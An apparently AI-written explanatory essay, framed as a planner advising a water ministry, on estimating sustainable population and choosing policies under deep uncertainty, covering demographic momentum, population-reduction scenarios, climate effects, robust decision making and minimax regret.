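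> The ministry has to choose the way of living, the risk of shortage it will accept and the share of water it leaves in the rivers. Until it decides, the plan uses a default of 42 million people, which the ministry is asked to confirm or replace before approving the plan. The default assumes present habits and technology and a dry year, because running out of water would do more harm than leaving some unused. Leaving 60% of the water in the rivers instead of 30% would lower every figure by 43%, taking the default to 24 million. The default would rise to 53 million once better irrigation is working, and fall to 38 million if dry-year flow dropped to 54 cubic kilometres. Two climate models put the chance that dry years will be no worse than today's for the rest of the century at 55% and 85%, and there is no good basis for choosing between them. World estimates are a poor guide to this country's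 rivers. The more useful ones run from about 3 billion people, with $20,000 each and 2019 technology, to about 10 billion on a plain diet with much better farming. This range excludes the widely reported 2.5 billion, because the published method does not reproduce it and it specifies no living standard. The median of past estimates, 7.7 billion, mixes bare survival with comfort, and ceilings above 200 billion leave no room for other species.

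This reply gives the ministry a figure for its model without hiding the choices behind it. The default is still a risk because busy officials tend to keep the number already there. Asking them to confirm the number makes this less likely. The planner can also store the conditions in the same file as the number so that the next user sees them.

The default also involves the kind of judgement Rudner described. The planner has judged that a shortage would be worse than unused water, and it gives that as its reason. A ministry that disagrees can use the average-year column instead.

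The model still accepts only one population at a time, but the planner can rerun it for 24 million, 53 million and 70 million people in a few minutes and show which parts of the plan change.

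## Plans that do not depend on knowing the figure

If the planner reruns the ministry's model for 24, 53 and 70 million people, some parts of the plan will not change. Mending leaky pipes is worthwhile in all three runs. So is limiting pumping from the aquifer, because the right limit depends on how fast rain refills the aquifer, not on how many people live above it. Before estimating a sustainable population, an adviser can ask which decisions depend on the estimate.

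| Decision | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Mend leaky pipes | The cost of repairs and the value of the water saved |
| Limit pumping from the aquifer | How much rain refills it each year |
| Size the next reservoir | The population projection for the next few decades |
| Fund contraception | How many people want it and can't get it |
| Found a new city in a dry valley | How many people the valley's water can supply |

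Only the new city needs an estimate of a sustainable population, and that estimate is for one valley.

According to *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*, the demographer Ansley Coale told American colleagues in 1968 that even half or three-quarters of the country's population could ruin its drinking water if nobody restricted waste. Demographers who shared this view preferred to regulate pollution directly. Population still matters under such rules, because twice as many people with the same sewage works produce about twice as much sewage. But a ministry can set a limit on sewage without knowing the best population size.

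### Demographic momentum

Population size also responds slowly to policy, mainly because of demographic momentum. The number of people who are already young or old keeps a population growing or shrinking after birth rates change.

Suppose everyone in a country lives to 90 and has children at about 30. The country has 30 million people under 30, 20 million aged 30 to 59, and 10 million aged 60 or older. Couples then switch overnight to having either one child or two (the replacement level here).

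| Years after the switch | Two children per couple | One child per couple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 million | 60 million |
| 30 | 80 million | 65 million |
| 60 | 90 million | 53 million |
| 90 | 90 million | 26 million |

With two children per couple, the population still grows by half, because the large young generation replaces a much smaller old one. Even with one child per couple, the country has more people after 30 years than at the start. Momentum can also shrink a population. If the country began with 10 million young people and 30 million old ones, its population would halve even if every couple had two children.

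The world's population is still growing. The UN Population Division expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. This increase is why Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak thirty years after fertility falls below replacement.

### What policy could change by 2100

*Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems* (Bradshaw and Brook, 2014) calculates how much different changes in births and deaths would alter the world population. Bradshaw later led the study that put the sustainable population at 2.5 billion, so he is unlikely to be playing down the subject. The calculation starts from the 7.1 billion people alive in 2013 and moves each age group forward a year at a time.

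| Scenario | People in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Birth and death rates stay as they were in 2013 | 10.4 billion |
| 2 billion extra deaths in five years from 2056 | 8.4 billion |
| No births from unintended pregnancies | 7.3 billion |
| One child per woman by 2100 | About 7 billion |
| 6 billion extra deaths in five years from 2041 | 5.1 billion |
| One child per woman by 2045 | 3.5 billion |

The catastrophes change the total less than one might expect, partly because Bradshaw and Brook assumed that fertility would double afterwards and then slowly fall back. The last row shows that a very fast fall in births could change this century's total a great deal. But such a fall would require something like China's one-child limit applied worldwide, and even China's limit did little at first to lower fertility.

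The third row is more relevant to a government that rejects coercion. Bradshaw and Brook removed 15.8% of births, which they got by dividing 33 million unplanned births by 208 million pregnancies, when they should have divided by births. By their own figures, at least 52 million of those pregnancies ended in miscarriage or abortion, so at least 21% of births were unplanned. However, some unplanned births are only badly timed, and those couples might have had the child later anyway. Dividing by pregnancies understates the possible reduction in births, and counting badly timed births overstates it, so 7.3 billion is a rough guide to what voluntary family planning could achieve at best.

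Narrower measures have less effect on population size. Population Connection's *UN population scenarios* reports that if births to girls under 18 ended, the population would never reach 10 billion, compared with the UN's expected peak of 10.3 billion. The better reason to prevent those births is the girls' health and schooling. Policies to raise fertility also have only modest effects, according to *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*.

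Critics of Bradshaw and Brook accept most of the arithmetic but dispute the conclusion. HuffPost published a reply pointing out that cutting fossil fuels is no quick fix either, because cuts over five or ten years barely affect warming for two or three decades. In a reply also titled *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, Cafaro argues that the long delay is a reason to start sooner.

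That argument is stronger for a plan that runs to 2176 than for one that ends in 2050. When Bradshaw and Brook extended the scenario in which fertility reaches one child per woman by 2100, the population fell to half its 2013 size by 2130 and a quarter by 2158. They call 2153 the earliest date for a world of 2 billion. But their faster scenario would reach 2 billion around 2120 if the population kept shrinking by about 2.8% a year.

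*A world of 4 billion?* (Nater, 2026) describes a study that argues for a gradual fall to 4 billion people or fewer by 2200. Reaching 4 billion from a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s would require a decline of about 0.8% a year, which corresponds to roughly 1.6 births per woman. That is slightly below the 1.75 in the standard climate scenario's extension to 2300, so the world could come fairly close to the target without adopting it.

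### How much a smaller population would help the climate

*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) compares a shrinking world population with one that levels off above today's size. The two populations differ by billions of people in 2200, but the temperatures differ by less than 0.1°C.

The reason is timing, as a simplified calculation shows. If people emit 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year and cut that steadily to zero over 80 years, they emit 1,600 billion tonnes in total. If the population starts at the same size but ends up 20% larger than in the first case, most of the extra people arrive when each person emits very little, so they add only about 107 billion tonnes, or 7%. At the usual estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, that adds about 0.05°C.

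Other researchers report much larger effects. *Procreating in an Overpopulated World* cites a finding that half a birth fewer per woman could provide almost a third of the emission cuts needed to avoid catastrophic climate change. Budolfson and colleagues discuss a similar estimate, that lower fertility could reduce yearly emissions by 35% by 2100. They think this estimate can be correct but misleading, because if yearly emissions are small by then, cutting them by 35% makes little difference to the total in the air.

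Their result is persuasive for warming, and it held in a test with more than 6°C of warming. It provides much less evidence about the ministry's rivers. *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc, 2026) extends the argument to natural resources in general, but Kuruc also co-wrote the climate study, so the paper is not independent support. The Musk Foundation, whose founder often warns about falling birth rates, helped fund the climate study. A planner should mention this, just as it should mention Population Matters' support for the 2.5 billion estimate.

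### Cohen's question about the next 25 years

Cohen would rather ask what people need to do and learn in the next 25 years than how many of them Earth can support. Cohen's earlier essay gives the examples of more than 200 million women who wanted no more children but lacked modern contraception, about 124 million children out of school, and roughly 750 million hungry people. A government can act on all of these without a projection, whether Earth's limit is 4 billion or 16 billion. *Population and Climate Change* reports that the demographer John Bongaarts also favours voluntary family planning as a way to reduce climate risk. Since the women in Cohen's example already want contraception, there is still a case for providing it even if Budolfson and colleagues are right that the climate benefit is tiny.

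The ministry's plan is six times as long, but the ministry can treat it as six decisions, each made by people who know more than their predecessors. Its task now is to do what is useful in the next 25 years without closing off choices that later governments may need.

### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe a method they developed at RAND, an American research institute, for making decisions under deep uncertainty. They call uncertainty "deep" when people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of different outcomes. The sustainable population is uncertain in all three ways.

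Their method, robust decision making, looks for a plan that does reasonably well in many futures, compared with the alternatives. A planner would go through it roughly as follows:

1. List the possible plans, the things nobody controls (such as rainfall), the ways the parties would judge success, and one or more models that connect them.
2. Run every plan through hundreds, thousands or even millions of futures.
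3. Find the futures in which a promising plan does badly, and work out what they have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those futures, and run it again.
5. Tell the people deciding which futures still defeat the plan, so that they know what they are betting on.

Lempert and colleagues looked for robust plans for global sustainable development, using a simple model called Wonderland and four different standards for judging the results. They first tested fixed policies, from keeping current policies to a crash programme of environmental spending, and none was robust. A plan with ten-year environmental targets did better but still did badly in some futures. They then added a "safety valve", which lets governments relax a target when meeting it costs too much. This version did well in most futures by all four standards. They warn that the exercise was too simple to guide real policy.

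Lempert and David Groves described in 2010 how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency east of Los Angeles, used the method on its own plan. They found that the existing plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change affected imported water more than expected, or less rain soaked into the ground. Letting the agency adjust the plan as conditions changed removed 72% of the high-cost results. Starting water recycling and groundwater storage earlier, and adding efficiency measures and storm-water capture if shortages seemed likely, removed more than 80%. These results come from a model. They show that the revised plan works better in the futures Lempert and Groves tested, but they don't show that it has saved the agency money.

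### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

The agency's revised plan is adaptive, meaning it specifies which conditions to monitor and how to respond if they change. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends building these responses into a policy from the start. Otherwise each change to the policy needs a new political fight, and officials may keep a policy long after the reasons for it have gone, as happened with China's birth limits.

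London's flood defences are an example. Under its plan for the Thames estuary, the Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, and brings work forward or delays it as they change. A review published in 2023 moved the deadline for raising the defences upriver of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency does not need to decide until about 2040 whether to replace the barrier itself.

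A warning sign has to appear early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose the ministry's reservoirs can serve 45 million people, a new one takes 15 years to build, and the population grows by 0.5% a year:

population at which building must start = 45 million ÷ 1.005¹⁵ ≈ 41.8 million

With 40 million people now, the country would reach that number in about nine years. If the ministry waited until people ran short of water, it would be 15 years late.

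| Warning sign | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| The population reaches 41.8 million | Start building the next reservoir |
| The water table falls for five years in a row | Cut pumping permits by a tenth |
| Dry-year river flow drops from 60 to 54 cubic kilometres | Lower the planning default from 42 to 38 million |

### Three plans and three possible limits

A planner can choose a policy without knowing how many people Earth can sustain. In an invented example, an international body doesn't know whether the limit is 3, 8 or 12 billion. It can expand the supply of food, water and energy (plan A), cut each person's impact and fund voluntary family planning (plan B), or change nothing (plan C). The planner scores each plan out of 100 for each possible limit.

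Regret is how far a plan's score falls below the best score for the same future:

regret = best plan's score − this plan's score

The table gives the regret in brackets after each score.

| Plan | Limit is 3 billion | Limit is 8 billion | Limit is 12 billion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expand supply | 20 (40) | 60 (10) | 90 (5) | 40 |
| B: cut impact, fund family planning | 60 (0) | 70 (0) | 65 (30) | **30** |
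| C: no change | 10 (50) | 50 (20) | 95 (0) | 50 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who lack probabilities should choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is plan B. Plan B is also the best plan whether the limit is 3 billion or 8 billion, so the body can ignore any dispute between those two figures. The only question worth more research is whether Earth can sustain 12 billion.

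Suppose new evidence rules out 3 billion, and p is the probability that the limit is 12 billion. The expected scores are then:

A = 60 + 30p

B = 70 − 5p

C = 50 + 45p

Plan B has the highest expected score when p is below 29%, plan A when p is between 29% and 67%, and plan C when p is above 67%. The body still doesn't need an exact probability. If its experts' estimates range from 35% to 60%, all of them should choose plan A.

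The planner can also revise the plans. With 3 billion still possible, plan B does badly only if the limit turns out to be high. An adaptive version could start with plan B, reserve sites for new reservoirs and solar farms, and build on them if crop yields and water tables hold up. It might score 55, 68 and 80, which would make its largest regret 15, half of plan B's.

### The values in the scores

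These scores are judgements, not measurements. Plan B gets only 65 in the 12-billion case because people give up meat, travel or water that they could safely have kept, and how much that matters is a value judgement. Someone who minds it more might give plan B 50, which would raise its largest regret to 45 and make plan A the choice. Someone who prizes wild rivers might give plan B 80. Once 3 billion was ruled out, the 12-billion case would then need a probability above 50%, instead of 29%, for plan A to beat plan B.

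The scores also depend on the planner's view about population size. Plan B scores lower on the total view if family planning means that fewer people with good lives are born, but on the average view that is not a loss in itself.

Lempert and colleagues score every plan under each party's values and look for one that does tolerably well under all of them. This works when the parties' views differ in degree. It may fail when one side regards the other's preferred result as a disaster, and the planner should then report the conflict instead of hiding it in an average.

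### The case for planning on a low figure

Some writers think deep uncertainty is a reason to assume a low limit. *Procreating in an Overpopulated World* quotes the philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, who argues that a smaller population has more ways to cope with scarcity and puts fewer lives at risk if things go wrong. Cohen says that uncertainty about the future doesn't excuse inaction today, just as he wears a seatbelt without expecting a crash.

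The example's scores partly support this. Planning for 3 billion when the limit is 12 billion loses 30 points, while planning for 12 billion when it is 3 billion loses 50. But the choice also depends on how likely each limit is. If those were the only two possibilities, plan B would have a higher expected score than plan C only if the chance of the low limit was above 37.5%. If the body considered ecological collapse bad enough to give plan C a score of −440 in the low case, that threshold would fall to 6%. Much of the argument over precaution is about how bad such a collapse would be.

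Caution also harms people, which the seatbelt comparison leaves out because wearing a seatbelt has almost no downside. If the ministry refuses to irrigate more land because the world might already be too full, food prices rise and the poorest families eat less. If it blocks new housing, young couples stay in crowded flats. These people are harmed even if the low estimate turns out to be wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle rules out every option, since doing nothing has risks too. Precaution could also be an argument for more people, since Budolfson and colleagues find that a smaller population would lose innovations that benefit everyone.

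Precaution is most dangerous when it leads governments to control births. Romania restricted abortion and contraception from the 1960s to the 1980s to raise its birth rate. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories* reports that many more women died from illegal abortions and large numbers of children ended up in orphanages. China used force to lower its birth rate. Both countries did immediate and certain harm to women for a benefit that depended on a forecast.

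Caution is easier to defend when it applies to damage that people can't undo. A drained aquifer may collapse and never hold as much water again, but the ministry can raise a pumping limit next year if it proves too strict. The ministry can also compensate farmers and households for the water they give up, so that the people who benefit from caution help pay for it.

### What robustness leaves out

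A plan's robustness depends on which futures the planner lists. In the example, ruling out a limit of 3 billion reduces the largest regrets to 10 for plan A, 30 for plan B and 20 for plan C, so Savage's rule switches from plan B to plan A. Adding an extreme possibility to the original list can cause the same switch. If the planner adds a limit of 40 billion and gives plans A, B and C scores of 92, 55 and 99 under it, plan B's largest regret rises to 44 and the rule again selects plan A. An official who wanted plan A could therefore get it selected by adding a single extreme limit to the list.

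Standard datasets can unintentionally leave out possible futures. IIASA explains that Samir KC's population scenarios to 2300 omit one of the five standard pathways, in which deep inequality persists, because the method assumes that countries gradually become more alike. An AI planner that used only the other four would not test the ministry's plan against a future in which countries stay deeply unequal.

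Lempert and colleagues asked a group of RAND experts to imagine surprises, then tested their plan against those too. An AI planner could write thousands more scenarios, but models tend to give similar answers to open questions, so many may be variations on a few ideas. Lempert and colleagues relied on people to suggest plans and spot patterns, and on computers to search for cases that prove them wrong. The ministry could divide the work the same way by asking farmers, engineers and opponents of the plan to add futures.

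Savage's rule can also favour timid plans, because it ignores how likely each future is. Under this rule, the body would choose plan B even if it were 99% sure that Earth could sustain 12 billion people, giving up almost 30 points to guard against the remaining 1%. Bold projects often do very well in some futures and badly in others, so judging plans only by their largest regret tends to rule them out. A planner that has even rough probabilities should therefore show the expected scores beside the regrets.
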